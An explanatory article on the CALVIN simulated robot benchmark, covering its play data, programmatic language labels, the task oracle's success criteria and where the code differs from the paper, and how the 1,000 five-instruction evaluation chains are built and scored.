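# How the CALVIN robot benchmark scores chains of instructions

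## What CALVIN is and what it asks a robot to do

CALVIN, short for Composing Actions from Language and Vision, is a simulated benchmark for robot arms that follow written instructions. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021), the University of Freiburg paper that introduced the benchmark, gives this example of a test: "open drawer", "push block in drawer", "pick object from drawer", "stack blocks", "close drawer". The robot receives the next instruction only after it has carried out the current one. If it opens the drawer and pushes a block in but cannot get the block out again, the run stops and it scores 2 out of 5, even if it could have stacked the blocks and closed the drawer.

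Each instruction corresponds to one of the 34 subtasks that CALVIN defines. The robot receives it as a full sentence, such as "grasp the handle of the drawer and open it". Five instructions given in a row, without resetting the scene in between, make an instruction chain. A program called the task oracle decides whether a subtask is done by comparing the simulator's state at the start of the subtask with its state later. CALVIN's headline score, the average length, is the mean number of subtasks completed per chain over 1,000 chains.

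### The desk and its four versions

The robot is a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven degrees of freedom and a two-fingered gripper. It works at a desk that has a drawer and a cabinet with a sliding door. The desk also holds a button that toggles a green LED, a switch for a light bulb, and three rectangular blocks of different shapes, coloured red, blue and pink. PyBullet, a physics engine, simulates how the arm and objects move.

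CALVIN has four versions of the desk, called environments A, B, C and D. They differ in their textures and in the positions of the sliding door, drawer, button and switch. The desk, the robot and the fixed camera are in the same place in all four.

Of the 34 subtasks, 26 involve rotating, pushing, lifting, placing, stacking or unstacking the blocks. Of those 26, 21 specify a colour, so the robot has to pick out the right block as well as handle it. The other eight subtasks are opening and closing the drawer, sliding the door left or right, and turning the two lights on and off. Mees and colleagues deliberately used plain, single-coloured shapes because they judged the control problem hard enough already, but they left open the possibility of adding more realistic objects if the field outgrew these.

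### From images and a sentence to movements

CALVIN tests a policy, the learned controller that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, write it as a function π(a | s, l), which gives the probability of each possible action a when the robot observes s and the instruction is l. The observation s is what the robot's sensors pick up, which is usually much less than the full state of the world. CALVIN's simulator holds the exact position and orientation of every block, and the oracle relies on that information, but Mees and colleagues withheld it from their own policies to keep the test closer to real conditions.

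A policy's input comes mainly from two cameras. One is fixed and covers the whole scene, and the other is mounted on the gripper and shows what the fingers are about to touch. The README in the code repository, by Mees, Hermann and colleagues, lists colour images of 200 by 200 pixels for the fixed camera and 84 by 84 for the gripper camera. CALVIN also provides depth maps for both cameras, data from a tactile sensor, and readings of the arm's pose (the position and orientation of the gripper, its opening width, and the seven joint positions). Researchers choose which of these to use, so two policies with published CALVIN scores may have used different inputs.

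The policy outputs continuous actions at 30 Hz, with no ready-made moves such as "grasp" or "pull" to choose from. An action can be a target pose for the gripper in the room's coordinates, a small displacement from the gripper's current pose, or a set of joint positions, and it always includes a command to open or close the fingers. The first two formats use seven numbers: three for position, three for orientation and one for the gripper. Mees and colleagues expected absolute poses to suit movements right across the desk, and relative ones to suit fine work such as grasping and stacking. Control is closed-loop, so the policy receives an observation of each action's result before producing the next action and can correct itself if a block slips.

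CALVIN does not prescribe how a policy should learn. Mees and colleagues mention reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, as an option, but their own baseline uses imitation learning. In imitation learning, a person steers the robot while a computer records the sensor readings and the person's actions, and a neural network learns to reproduce the person's action from the same observation. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to make the sum over time steps of log π(aₜ | sₜ, l) as large as possible, where aₜ is the action the person took at step t. This is ordinary supervised learning. Mees (2023) explains its known weakness in *Interactive Language Instructable Robot Learning*: a small mistake puts the robot into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make a larger one. These errors compound, which matters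 more the longer the robot has to keep going.

Many newer policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Researchers build a VLA by taking a pretrained vision-language model, which has already learned to relate images and text, and training it further to output robot actions. In the standard design that *World Pilot* (2026) describes, the vision-language model encodes the images and the instruction, and a second component, the action generator, turns the result into movements. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) contrasts two ways of generating actions. OpenVLA divides each dimension of an action into discrete tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words, while π0 generates a short run of continuous actions at once. Most VLAs still learn from demonstrations that pair images, an instruction and the actions taken, as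 *LA4VLA* (2026) points out, so training a VLA is mostly imitation learning that starts from a pretrained model. Pretraining helps a VLA recognize a drawer more than it helps it predict what happens when the drawer is pulled, because, according to *World Pilot*, pairs of images and captions do not capture how a scene changes under actions. In later versions of the CALVIN README, Mees and colleagues list models that beat the original baseline, including several VLAs such as FLOWER and DeeR-VLA.

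### Play data, almost all of it unlabelled

CALVIN includes about 24 hours of training data, or some 2.4 million time steps, with roughly six hours from each environment. Three people produced it by steering the simulated arm with a virtual-reality headset. They had no training and no information about the subtasks the robot would later face. Mees and colleagues gave them a single guideline, to "explore the environment without dropping objects from the table".

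Recordings like these, in which people steer the robot freely without assigned tasks, are called play data. In *Learning Latent Plans from Play*, Lynch, Khansari and colleagues (2019) argued for using them. Researchers usually have an expert demonstrate one task repeatedly, then cut the recordings into segments and label them, and they reset the scene after each attempt. Play data requires none of these steps. It is also more varied, because people following their curiosity open a drawer in several different ways, and sometimes fumble and try again. Their movements aren't random, though, since someone who sees a button tends to press it. On their own simulated desk, Lynch and colleagues found that play covered 4.2 times as much of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of 18 tasks collected in the same time, and 14.4 times as much as random movement.

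Play data has no labels saying what the operator was trying to do, and perhaps the operator could not have said. Researchers therefore assign the goal afterwards. They cut a window of a second or two out of the recording, treat its last image as the goal, and train the policy to reproduce the recorded actions given the current image and that goal image. The goal is certain to be reachable, because the robot did reach it. CALVIN's 24 hours of play yield around 40 million such windows. However, people get from the same start to the same end by different routes, which gives the policy conflicting examples to copy. *DreamFormer* (2026) still lists this as a central difficulty of learning from play.

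A policy trained only in this way would need a picture of the desired result, but CALVIN provides a sentence. Lynch and Sermanet solved this by attaching sentences to a small fraction of the windows and training on both kinds of goal. Separate encoders map goal images and sentences into a shared space, and a single policy takes its goal from that space. The policy learns most of its motor skills from the unlabelled windows and needs the labelled ones mainly to connect words with goals. CALVIN's baseline works on the same principle, and the dataset is designed for it, with language labels on only 1% of the recorded data.

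Mees and colleagues used a program to label the clips instead of having people watch and describe them. The program drew random sequences of 64 frames, a little over two seconds, and compared the simulator's state in the first frame with its state in the last. If the difference matched the definition of one of the 34 subtasks, and no subtask had already been completed in the first half, the program attached a sentence from a prepared list of 389, about eleven per subtask. Test scores rest on the same kind of comparison between two simulator states, so whatever it overlooks can affect both the training labels and the scores. Mees notes that some subtasks occur less often in play than others, especially those that need another one first, such as lifting a block out of a drawer, which requires having put one there.

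### One instruction or five in a row

Mees and colleagues defined two evaluations. The simpler, Multi-Task Language Control (MTLC), tests subtasks one by one. The simulator starts from the first state of a demonstration that the policy has not seen, the policy gets the matching instruction, and the oracle checks the outcome. Each of the 34 subtasks gets ten attempts, or rollouts, for a total of 340. Starting from a real demonstration guarantees that the instruction is possible. But the person who recorded the demonstration was about to perform the subtask, so the arm may already be hovering near the drawer handle when the instruction to open the drawer arrives. A policy could do fairly well by continuing the likely motion from that pose and paying little attention to the words. Mees and colleagues suspected something like this in their own baseline, whose performance depended heavily on where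 the robot started.

The second evaluation, Long-Horizon MTLC (LH-MTLC), uses the 1,000 chains of five. The arm returns to a neutral position before each chain, so the policy must identify the first subtask from the sentence alone, without a hint from the arm's position. From the second instruction onwards, the arm, blocks, drawer and door start wherever the previous subtask left them. Both evaluations use sentences that do not occur in the training data, though they describe the same 34 subtasks.

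CALVIN uses chains because, according to Mees and colleagues, a useful household robot should be able to carry out any combination of tasks in any order, and people naturally describe a bigger job as a series of smaller ones. This requires the robot to get from the end of one subtask to the start of the next, which single-subtask tests don't measure. A robot that has just put a block in the cabinet has its hand in the wrong place for the light switch, and may have left the door in a position that no demonstration started from. When trained and tested in environment D, the baseline succeeded in 53.9% of its single-subtask rollouts but completed all five instructions in only 0.08% of chains. Five independent successes at the single-subtask rate would have given about 4.5%.

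Lynch and Sermanet had seen a milder version of the same thing. Their policy trained on play data fell from 68.6% success on single instructions to 52.1% on chains of four, while a policy trained on conventional demonstrations fell from 20.0% to 7.1%, a much larger relative drop. They observed that the play-trained policies tended to move well between tasks and recover from a failed first attempt, while the others soon ran into compounding errors.

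CALVIN builds directly on that work. Mees and colleagues modelled their desk on it, used its learning method as their baseline and enlarged the test.

| | Lynch and Sermanet | Mees and colleagues (CALVIN) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtasks | 18 | 34 |
| Longest chains | 4 instructions (925 chains) | 5 instructions (1,000 chains) |
| Environments | 1 | 4 |
| On the desk | 3 buttons, 1 block | 1 button, 1 switch, 3 coloured blocks |
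| Play data | about 7 hours | about 24 hours |
| Language labels | typed by people who watched the clips | assigned by a program from 389 sentences |

Because of the extra blocks, the policy has to connect individual words with what the camera sees. With one block on the desk, "pick up the block" can mean only one thing, but CALVIN's instructions for the red and blue blocks differ by a single word. The extra environments address a question that Lynch and Sermanet had left for future work, which was whether a policy trained on play in many rooms could cope with a room it had never seen. CALVIN's hardest setting is a tabletop version of this problem, with training in environments A, B and C and testing in D.

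However, CALVIN uses language more narrowly than its predecessor. Lynch and Sermanet's annotators could type whatever they liked about a randomly chosen clip, and they wrote instructions such as "slightly close your hand" and "do nothing" as well as ones about drawers and buttons. CALVIN attaches language only to clips in which the program has detected one of its 34 subtasks.

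## How the task oracle decides that a subtask is done

The task oracle has one yes/no test for each of the 34 subtasks. Each test compares the simulator state recorded when the subtask begins with a later state, and it passes if the required change has happened between them. For example, the test for "open drawer" passes when the drawer is at least 10 cm further out than it was at the start. The oracle does not use the camera images, the wording of the instruction or the robot's actions.

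### Why the length of an attempt makes no difference

The function depends only on s₀ and sₜ, not on the states between them or on t itself. Suppose one policy pulls the drawer open in one second, while another misses the handle twice and takes eight. Both runs start with the drawer closed and end with it open, so the oracle returns the same result for both.

Mees and colleagues call this a key advantage of their design, mainly because it makes recorded data quick to search. To find out whether someone completed a subtask in a stretch of play data, a program resets the simulator to the first frame, then to the last, and compares the two states. Checking a stretch of 2,000 frames takes no more work than checking one of 20. During a test, the evaluation program repeats the comparison after every step the robot takes, always against the same snapshot.

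The oracle measures change from the snapshot, so the same final scene can pass in one attempt and fail in another. If the drawer is 6 cm open when the instruction arrives, the policy has to pull it out to 16 cm. If the drawer is already fully open, no behaviour can satisfy "open drawer". Movement within one attempt adds up, so a policy that pushes a block 6 cm to the right, lets go, and later pushes it another 6 cm passes, because the block is then 12 cm from its position in the snapshot.

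Each state records the position, orientation and velocity of every block, and everything the block touches. It also records the joint positions of the drawer and sliding door (how far each has slid along its rail), whether each light is on, and what the robot touches. Each contact entry identifies the other object and the part touched, so the oracle can distinguish a block on the table top from one in the drawer. Apart from these contacts, the tests ignore where the arm is, so the gripper can be anywhere after it closes the drawer.

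### The criteria for the 34 subtasks

The middle column of the table below gives the criteria from the paper by Mees and colleagues, and the right-hand column shows which parts of the simulator state the code uses to test them. The number in brackets is the number of subtasks in each family.

| Subtasks | Required change between the snapshot and the later state | What the oracle reads |
|---|---|---|
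| Rotate a block right or left (6) | The block turns more than 60° clockwise (right) or counterclockwise (left) about the vertical axis, and no more than 30° about either horizontal axis | Block orientation, position and contacts |
| Push a block right or left (6) | The block moves more than 10 cm in that direction and touches a surface in both states | Block position and contacts |
| Move the sliding door left or right (2) | The door moves at least 12 cm | Joint position |
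| Open or close the drawer (2) | The drawer moves at least 10 cm out or in | Joint position |
| Lift a block from the table (3) | The gripper raises the block at least 5 cm, having not touched it in the snapshot | Block height and contacts |
| Lift a block from the drawer (3) | As above, at least 5 cm | Block height and contacts |
| Lift a block from the cabinet (3) | As above, but at least 3 cm | Block height and contacts |
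| Place a block in the cabinet or the drawer (2) | The gripper holds the block up in the snapshot, and the block is in the cabinet or drawer later | Contacts of block and robot |
| Push a block into the drawer (1) | The block touches the table in the snapshot and is in the drawer later | Block contacts |
| Stack blocks (1) | One block comes to lie on another, and the gripper no longer touches it | Block contacts and velocity |
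| Unstack blocks (1) | A block comes off the one below it, having been free of the gripper in the snapshot | Block contacts and velocity |
| Turn the light bulb on or off (2) | The switch goes down (on) or up (off), and the bulb changes accordingly | Light state |
| Turn the LED on or off (2) | The robot presses the button, and the LED changes accordingly | Light state |

The paper gives no reason for the lower threshold in the cabinet. The reason may be that a block there has less room above it.

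The code builds all 34 tests from about ten general functions. For example, one function handles every rotation, and "rotate red block right" applies it to the red block with an angle of −60°. The subtask names and most of the thresholds are in a separate configuration file, so new subtasks are easy to define, but the thresholds in an installed copy can differ from the paper's, which the table lists. Readers who need the exact values behind a published score can check the configuration file of the version used.

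### Conditions that appear only in the code

The functions are stricter than the paper's table in several places and looser in at least one. The details below come from a recent copy of the code.

For a rotation to count, the block must also end up within 10 cm of where it started, unless the configuration file sets another limit, and it must be touching something besides the robot. Turning a block in mid-air therefore doesn't count until the robot has put it down. The 10 cm limit equals the threshold for a push, so with these values a block can never count as both rotated and pushed sideways in the same comparison. The function compares only the first and last orientation and expresses the turn as an angle between −180° and 180°. The oracle therefore counts a 200° turn to the left as a turn to the right, because it leaves the block in the same orientation as a 160° turn to the right.

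For a push, only the distance to the right or left matters, and the block may also drift towards or away from the robot. The code ignores contact with the gripper, so the block can still be between the fingers when the push is counted, provided it rests on a surface. The code also doesn't check that the robot pushed the block. Picking it up and setting it down 11 cm further along passes too, because it gives the same two states. However, the block must still touch everything it touched in the snapshot, apart from the robot, a condition that is only implied in the paper's table. A block that slid off the table into the open drawer therefore doesn't count as a sideways push, nor does one that was leaning against another block and has moved away from it.

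In a successful lift, the block must touch the gripper and nothing else. It must also have been touching the right surface in the snapshot, which is how the oracle tells "lift red block from the drawer" from "lift red block from the table". According to the paper, the gripper must not be touching the block at the start, but the line of code that would enforce this is commented out. A gripper that already has its fingers around a block on the table can therefore pass by raising it. Mees and colleagues note in the README's changelog that they changed the criteria for pushing and lifting, so the paper may describe a different version from the one in the code.

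The tests for placing a block require the robot to have lifted it already. In the snapshot, the gripper must be touching exactly one object, a block, and the block must be touching only the gripper. Later, the block must be touching the cabinet or drawer, and the gripper must have let go of it, a condition the paper's table does not mention. The tests do not depend on the block's colour, and CALVIN's instructions for them do not mention it. For example, "put the grasped object in the slider" specifies only the destination.

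"Push into drawer" also accepts any of the three blocks. In the snapshot, the block may touch only the table, which rules out contact with the gripper, and in the later state it must touch the drawer. According to a comment in the code, the gripper may not touch the block at the end either, but the line meant to enforce this searches for the robot's number in a list of number pairs and so never finds it. A block that is in the drawer but still between the fingers can therefore pass. As with sideways pushes, the oracle does not check whether the robot pushed the block, so a block that the robot lifted over the edge and dropped into the drawer would also pass.

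The code detects stacking from contacts and doesn't compare the blocks' heights, although the paper describes the task as putting a block "on top of another block". Stacking succeeds if a block that touched no other block in the snapshot now touches at least one, and touches nothing else, including the table and the gripper. Such a block must be resting on other blocks, because one standing beside another would still touch the table. Unstacking succeeds if a block that touched only other blocks in the snapshot now touches none. The block can end up in the gripper or on the table, and the paper allows pushing it off. The test fails if the block slides down and comes to rest against the block it was on.

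Stacking and unstacking are also the only subtasks with a speed limit. At the end of a stack or the start of an unstack, the block must be moving at less than 1 metre per second along each axis and turning at less than 1 radian per second about each axis. The limit on movement is loose, since a block has to fall about 5 cm to reach it. It mostly prevents the oracle from counting a block that hits another one at speed and bounces off.

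The remaining tests, for the lights, the drawer and the sliding door, are the simplest. For the lights, the code checks that the light was off in the snapshot and is on later, or the reverse. It does not check the switch, the button or the robot's fingers. For the drawer and the sliding door, the code has two functions. One measures how far the joint has moved since the snapshot, and the other checks that the joint started on one side of a fixed position and finished beyond a second one. The paper's wording, "at least 10 cm", matches the first function.

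### A worked example

Suppose the instruction is "push the blue block to the right". The coordinates here are invented and in metres, with x increasing to the right, y across the depth of the desk and z upwards. In the start snapshot, the blue block is on the desk at (0.00, −0.10, 0.46). The table shows five possible later states.

| Later position of the blue block | Movement to the right | Circumstances | Result |
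|---|---|---|---|
| (0.11, −0.10, 0.46) | 11 cm | On the table | Pass |
| (0.09, −0.10, 0.46) | 9 cm | On the table | Fail |
| (0.09, −0.02, 0.46) | 9 cm | On the table, after a diagonal movement of 12 cm | Fail |
| (0.11, −0.10, 0.52) | 11 cm | In the gripper, 6 cm above its starting height | Fail |
| (0.11, −0.10, 0.46) | 11 cm | On the table, but it was touching the pink block in the snapshot and no longer does | Fail |

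The first two rows show the basic rule. The oracle subtracts the x coordinate in the snapshot from the later one and compares the difference with 0.10. It gives no partial credit, so moving the block 9 cm counts the same as not moving it. But the attempt continues, and if the policy pushes the block the remaining distance before time runs out, the next comparison succeeds.

The third row fails because too much of the block's movement was across the desk's depth, although the block travelled further than in the first row. The fourth fails because the block no longer touches a surface, but the same pair of states would pass the test for "lift blue block from the table". If the block in the second row had also turned 70° counterclockwise, the push would still fail but "rotate blue block left" would pass. The last row fails only because of the contact rule in the code. It would pass under the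 paper's criterion, which requires the block to move more than 10 cm and touch a surface in both frames.

### The oracle also labels the training data

CALVIN's code can check a given list of subtasks, which is enough when the instruction is already known. It can also run all 34 tests on a pair of states and return every subtask whose test passes, so the oracle can also be used to label play data.

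When Mees and colleagues used the task oracle to label their 64-frame windows, they discarded any window in which the person had completed a subtask in the first half, because they wanted to include the movement that leads up to the subtask. Before a drawer opens, the arm has to travel to the handle, and a policy trained only on clips that begin with the hand on the handle would not learn to get there from elsewhere. If the person had pulled the drawer open by frame 30, the window was discarded, but one that started a second earlier could show both the approach and the pull.

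The labelling program always compares states the same length of time apart, so it can miss slow movements. If someone opened the drawer at a steady 4 cm per second, it would move only about 8.5 cm in 64 frames. No window would reach the threshold, and the program would never label the movement as "open drawer". A policy that opened the drawer equally slowly would still pass the test if it had enough time, because the criteria do not depend on how long the movement takes. The labelled examples therefore favour fast movements, in which the decisive change fits into a second or two.

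For each qualifying window, the program randomly picked one of the sentences people had written for the subtask. In an example from the paper, a window in which someone stacked two blocks could get a sentence about placing "the grasped block" on another block, or a more general one about stacking blocks. The program matched sentences to clips only by subtask, so "the grasped block" would describe the scene poorly if the block was on the table when the window began.

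Mees and colleagues report that 1% of the data has language labels. This figure seems to be the number of labelled windows divided by the number of time steps, since they also mention 20,000 language directives, which is about 0.8% of the 2.4 million recorded time steps. The share of frames that fall inside a labelled window must be considerably larger, because 20,000 windows of 64 frames would cover 1.28 million frames if none overlapped.

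### One set of definitions for training and testing

CALVIN uses the same tests to select labelled examples and to grade the policy, so an instruction means the same thing in training and evaluation. Every training clip labelled "push the blue block to the right" shows the block moving more than 10 cm, as the test requires. Human annotators, whom Lynch and Sermanet used in earlier work, might reasonably describe a 5 cm push in the same words. A policy that learned to push blocks 5 cm would then fail CALVIN's test despite doing what it was trained to do.

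The drawback is that a flawed definition affects both the labels and the scores, so the flaw doesn't show up in the scores. For example, if a person turned a block 200° to the left within the window, but less than 60° by the halfway point, the oracle would label the clip as a rotation to the right. A policy that copied the movement would then get credit for a rotation to the right in the test. Such clips are probably rare, because people seldom turn a block that far in a second, but they show why agreement between the labels and the scores is weak evidence that either is correct. Finding the error would take a person watching the clips or a second program with different definitions.

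Mistakes can also affect the labels alone. In the README, Mees and colleagues report a "major bug" that gave the datasets for environments ABC and ABCD wrong language annotations, and they tell anyone with an older download to replace it. They trace part of the problem to a bug in the simulator package, which they say affected only the generation of the language embeddings, the numerical versions of the sentences that a policy receives. Policies trained on the faulty files learned from wrong labels, but the oracle still graded them by the right criteria.

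### The oracle as a reward

The oracle can supply the reward signal that a policy needs in reinforcement learning. This reward is sparse, meaning that the policy receives nothing until it completes the subtask. CALVIN's simulator returns a reward of zero after every step by default, so a researcher has to add the oracle-based reward.

Mees and colleagues provide an example notebook that shows how to use the task oracle to train a policy for a single subtask, "move slider left". The program saves a snapshot of the state at the start of each episode and compares the current state with it after every action. When the door has moved far enough, the policy receives a reward of 10 and the episode ends. Otherwise it receives zero. The policy's only input is readings of the arm's pose, without camera images or a written instruction. The training algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for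 continuous actions.

Training on this sparse reward makes a policy's behavior depend much more on the oracle's criteria than imitation does. An imitating policy copies what people did in the labelled clips, and people usually keep pulling a drawer after it has passed 10 cm. A policy trained on the reward has no such examples, and the episode ends as soon as the criterion is met. The reward therefore doesn't encourage it to move the door past the threshold, or to move it in a way that a person would recognize as sliding a door open.

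## How the 1,000 instruction chains are built and run

The 34 subtasks can form about 45 million chains of five, but many are impossible to carry out because they would have the robot open a drawer that is already open or put down a block it isn't holding. Mees and colleagues therefore allow only chains that a robot can complete from a known starting scene. They also filter out repetitive chains, which leaves 1,000 unique ones.

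### Checking that a chain is possible

Exact positions matter little for this check. "Open drawer" makes sense if the drawer is closed, wherever the blocks are. A program can therefore use a symbolic state, a short list of facts such as "drawer closed", "LED off" and "red block on the table". Each subtask has preconditions, the facts that must be true before the robot can do it, and effects, the facts it changes.

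The program starts with a list of facts about the initial scene and checks the first subtask's preconditions against it. If they hold, the program updates the list with the subtask's effects and moves on to the next subtask. It rejects the chain as soon as a precondition fails. This process doesn't require a policy or the physics engine.

The table gives preconditions and effects for some of the subtasks. The paper does not list them, so they are inferred from the oracle's criteria and the layout of the desk. The file that generates the chains, `multistep_sequences.py`, contains the benchmark's own rules, which may be stricter.

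| Subtask | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | Drawer closed | Drawer open |
| Turn on LED | LED off | LED on |
| Lift red block from cabinet | Red block in the cabinet and not behind the door, gripper empty | Red block in the gripper |
| Place in drawer | A block in the gripper, drawer open | That block in the drawer, gripper empty |
| Push into drawer | A block on the table, drawer open | That block in the drawer |
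| Unstack blocks | One block on top of another, gripper empty | No block on top of another |

Mees and colleagues give "close the drawer" followed by "place in drawer" as an example of an infeasible sequence. The first instruction changes the drawer's state from open to closed, and the second needs it open.

The paper gives "move slider right", "move slider left", "move slider right" as an example of a cyclic sequence. The robot could carry out all three instructions, but the third repeats the first and puts the door back where the first left it. The filter still allows some chains in which the robot undoes its own work. In one of the paper's sample chains, the robot opens the drawer and later closes it, and in another it builds a stack and takes it apart.

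The last filter removes chains with near-duplicates, such as "push blue block left" and "push red block left". The paper does not define how similar two subtasks have to be. These two require the same movement and differ only in colour, so dropping one makes room for a different skill. But the filter also excludes chains that would test whether a policy can tell the two blocks apart within a single scene. Mees and colleagues saw their baseline sometimes perform the right movement on the wrong block, confusing red with blue.

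### One chain, step by step

The chain below is one of the paper's examples, with the instructions shortened. "Slider" is CALVIN's name for both the sliding door and the cabinet behind it. The paper does not show the starting scene, so suppose the door is on the right and hides the red block, the blue and pink blocks are on the table, and the light bulb is off.

| After | Door | Red block | Gripper | Light bulb |
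|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Right | In the cabinet, behind the door | Empty | Off |
| "move slider left" | Left | In the cabinet, within reach | Empty | Off |
| "lift red block from slider" | Left | In the gripper | Holding the red block | Off |
| "stack blocks" | Left | On the blue or the pink block | Empty | Off |
| "toggle light" | Left | On the blue or the pink block | Empty | On |
| "collapse stacked blocks" | Left | No longer on another block | Empty or holding the red block | On |

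The drawer and the LED do not change. Swapping the first two instructions would make the chain infeasible, since the robot cannot reach the red block while the door covers it. The last instruction also could not come before "stack blocks", since there would be nothing to collapse. The light instruction could come first without affecting any other step.

The check guarantees only that the chain is possible if the scene develops as the symbolic state predicts. If the arm brushes the switch on its way to the cabinet and turns the bulb on, the light is already on when the policy receives the fourth instruction, which is to turn it on. The oracle then cannot count that instruction as a success, because its test requires the bulb to be off in the start snapshot. The policy could prevent this by switching the bulb off before the fourth instruction begins, but none of the earlier instructions includes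 that step.

### Starting scenes and a fixed list of chains

Mees and colleagues vary the starting scene from chain to chain to test how well a policy generalizes. All the chains take place in environment D, whichever environments the policy was trained in. Two scores are directly comparable only if both policies were tested on the same chains from the same starting scenes, but the paper doesn't list the scenes or give the random seed for drawing the chains.

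In their changelog, Mees and colleagues list a "breaking change" to the benchmark's starting states in January 2022 and minor changes to the mix of subtasks in the chains a month later. Scores from before these changes therefore come from a somewhat different test.

The software installed on a computer can also affect the starting scenes. CALVIN's code creates them using a hash function, which turns text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. This presumably lets the code vary the scenes while keeping them repeatable. The original hash function comes from pyhash, a library that is awkward to install with current tools. The developer of a fork (a modified copy) of the repository by Mees and colleagues replaced the function with one that gives the same result in only about 95% of cases, and stored the original starting conditions in a file to avoid changing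 the test. Someone who replaced the library without such a file could get different scenes for some of the chains and see no error message.

Other developers store the chains as well. LoongForge's *CALVIN Evaluation*, a guide to running the benchmark within a larger software framework, lists a file of evaluation sequences as a prerequisite. Researchers usually treat the chains as a fixed set in published comparisons. For example, *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares its model with the baseline on the same 1,000 chains.

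### The evaluation loop

The following sketch shows how the evaluation program runs the chains.

```
for each of the 1,000 chains:
    set the door, drawer, lights and blocks to the starting scene
    put the arm in the neutral pose
    completed = 0

    for each subtask in the chain:
        snapshot = current simulator state
        instruction = test sentence for this subtask
        passed = false

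        repeat up to 360 times:
            action = policy(observation, instruction)
            carry out the action in the simulator
            if oracle(subtask, snapshot, current state) passes:
                passed = true
                leave the inner loop

        if not passed:
            end this chain
        completed = completed + 1

    record completed
```

The program has to take a new snapshot for every subtask, because many chains would otherwise be impossible to finish. In one of the paper's examples, the robot picks up the blue block and then places it in the cabinet. The test for placing can pass only if the snapshot shows a block in the gripper. A snapshot from the start of the chain would show an empty gripper, so the placement could never pass. "Close drawer" would have a similar problem in a chain that starts with the drawer closed, because the oracle would compare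 one closed drawer with another.

The policy moves to the next instruction only when it completes the current subtask, and it gets no credit for completing a different one. If the instruction is "turn on the LED" and the robot opens the drawer instead, the attempt continues. The robot still gets full credit if it presses the LED button before time runs out.

The program moves on as soon as an instruction passes, so the next one can arrive while the arm is still moving. A lift passes once the block is 5 cm above the table and touches only the gripper. If the next instruction is to place the block, the new snapshot shows the block touching only the gripper, as the test for placing requires. Other transitions are less convenient. After "open drawer", for example, the policy may have to start the next instruction with the drawer only just over 10 cm out and the hand still on the handle.

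To run their own model in this loop, researchers write a small class with three methods, which Mees and colleagues describe in the README. The program calls the first method once, to load the model. At every time step, it passes the current observation and the goal to `step()`, which returns an action. The third method, `reset()`, clears the policy's memory, and according to the README, the program calls it at the beginning of each "evaluation sequence". If that means a whole chain, memory could carry over from one instruction to the next. The sketch leaves out a `reset()` call before each new instruction because it is unconfirmed whether the program makes one.

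The difference could matter for policies that store recent images or plan several actions ahead. Chen and colleagues had their models plan a new series of actions every five steps. If the oracle judges a subtask complete after the first action of a series, a policy that still carried out the other four would spend a fraction of a second following the old instruction.

Clearing the memory would not change the scene. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing robot models, describes the physical state as carrying forward within a chain.

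### Twelve seconds per instruction

The usual limit is 360 steps for each instruction, the figure Chen and colleagues report. At CALVIN's 30 steps per second, that gives the robot 12 seconds. A complete chain can therefore take up to one minute of simulated time, and 1,000 chains up to almost 17 hours.

The twelve-second limit is much longer than the labelled training clips, which last a little over two seconds, so a policy that moves as fast as the people in the recordings has time to miss a handle and try again several times.

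The 360-step limit counts simulator steps, and the simulator waits for the policy to supply each action. A large model that takes half a second to compute an action therefore gets as many steps as a small one that takes a few milliseconds. On a real robot, the slow model would have to pause between movements or act on outdated images.

If the 360 steps run out, the chain ends. The robot gets no second attempt and never receives the remaining instructions, even if they don't depend on the failed one. In the worked example, a robot that drops the red block instead of stacking it could still turn on the light. Ending the chain makes sense when the remaining instructions do depend on the failed one, because a robot that has not stacked any blocks cannot take the stack apart.

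As a result, policies face different numbers of instructions, even though they all start the same 1,000 chains. The original baseline, trained and tested in environment D with only the fixed camera, completed the first subtask in 48.9% of chains, so about 490 chains reached a second instruction. About 130 reached a third, 26 a fourth and 5 a fifth. Ma and colleagues note that success rates for individual subtasks therefore have unequal denominators, and they use those rates only for diagnosis. A weak policy's rate for a subtask that usually comes late in a chain may be based on only a few attempts.

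### Why the arm starts in a neutral pose

Starting in a neutral pose prevents the policy from inferring the first subtask from the arm's position, as it can in the single-subtask evaluation. The baseline's performance depended heavily on that position, which Mees and colleagues suggest may be due to causal confusion. A policy that receives the arm's pose as an input can learn to predict the next action from it because the two are correlated in the recordings, even though the pose doesn't cause the action.

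The baseline's results are consistent with this. The table compares the single-subtask evaluation, which starts from a pose from a real demonstration, with the first subtask of a chain, which starts from the neutral pose. All four versions of the baseline were trained and tested in environment D.

| What the policy receives | Single-subtask evaluation | First subtask of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 53.9% | 48.9% |
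| Fixed camera and gripper camera | 51.8% | 34.4% |
| Fixed camera and tactile sensor | 54.2% | 28.5% |
| Both cameras, with depth | 46.1% | 28.2% |

The success rate was 5 to 26 percentage points lower from the neutral pose in all twelve combinations of sensors and training environments that Mees and colleagues tested. The three versions with a tactile sensor each lost at least 25 points, possibly because this sensor responds to contact at the fingertips, which is a strong clue when a demonstration starts with the hand on a handle but doesn't help when the hand is empty.

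The two evaluations differ in their mix of subtasks as well as in the arm's pose. The single-subtask evaluation gives all 34 subtasks the same number of attempts, but some subtasks start chains more often than others. "Place in drawer", for example, cannot come first if the gripper starts out empty. Some of the gap may therefore come from the mix of subtasks.

The arm starts in the neutral pose only for the first instruction. After that, its position can again narrow down what comes next. In all three of the paper's sample chains, an instruction to lift a block is followed immediately by one to place or stack it, since the robot can do little else while holding a block. A policy that has just lifted a block could guess that it has to put it down, and would need the instruction only to find out where. Returning the arm to neutral after every subtask would not remove this clue, because the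 block would still be in the gripper. It would also eliminate the transitions between subtasks, which the chains are meant to test.

### Some subtasks come up far more often than others

Mees and colleagues chart how often each subtask occurs in the 1,000 chains, and the distribution is very uneven. A policy that completes about four subtasks per chain faces roughly 4,400 of the 5,000 instructions, which would be about 130 per subtask if they were spread evenly. "Open drawer" and "place in slider" come up around 340 times each, while lifting a block out of the drawer comes up only about 50 times for all three colours combined. Stacking blocks comes up almost 190 times, but unstacking them only about 50 times.

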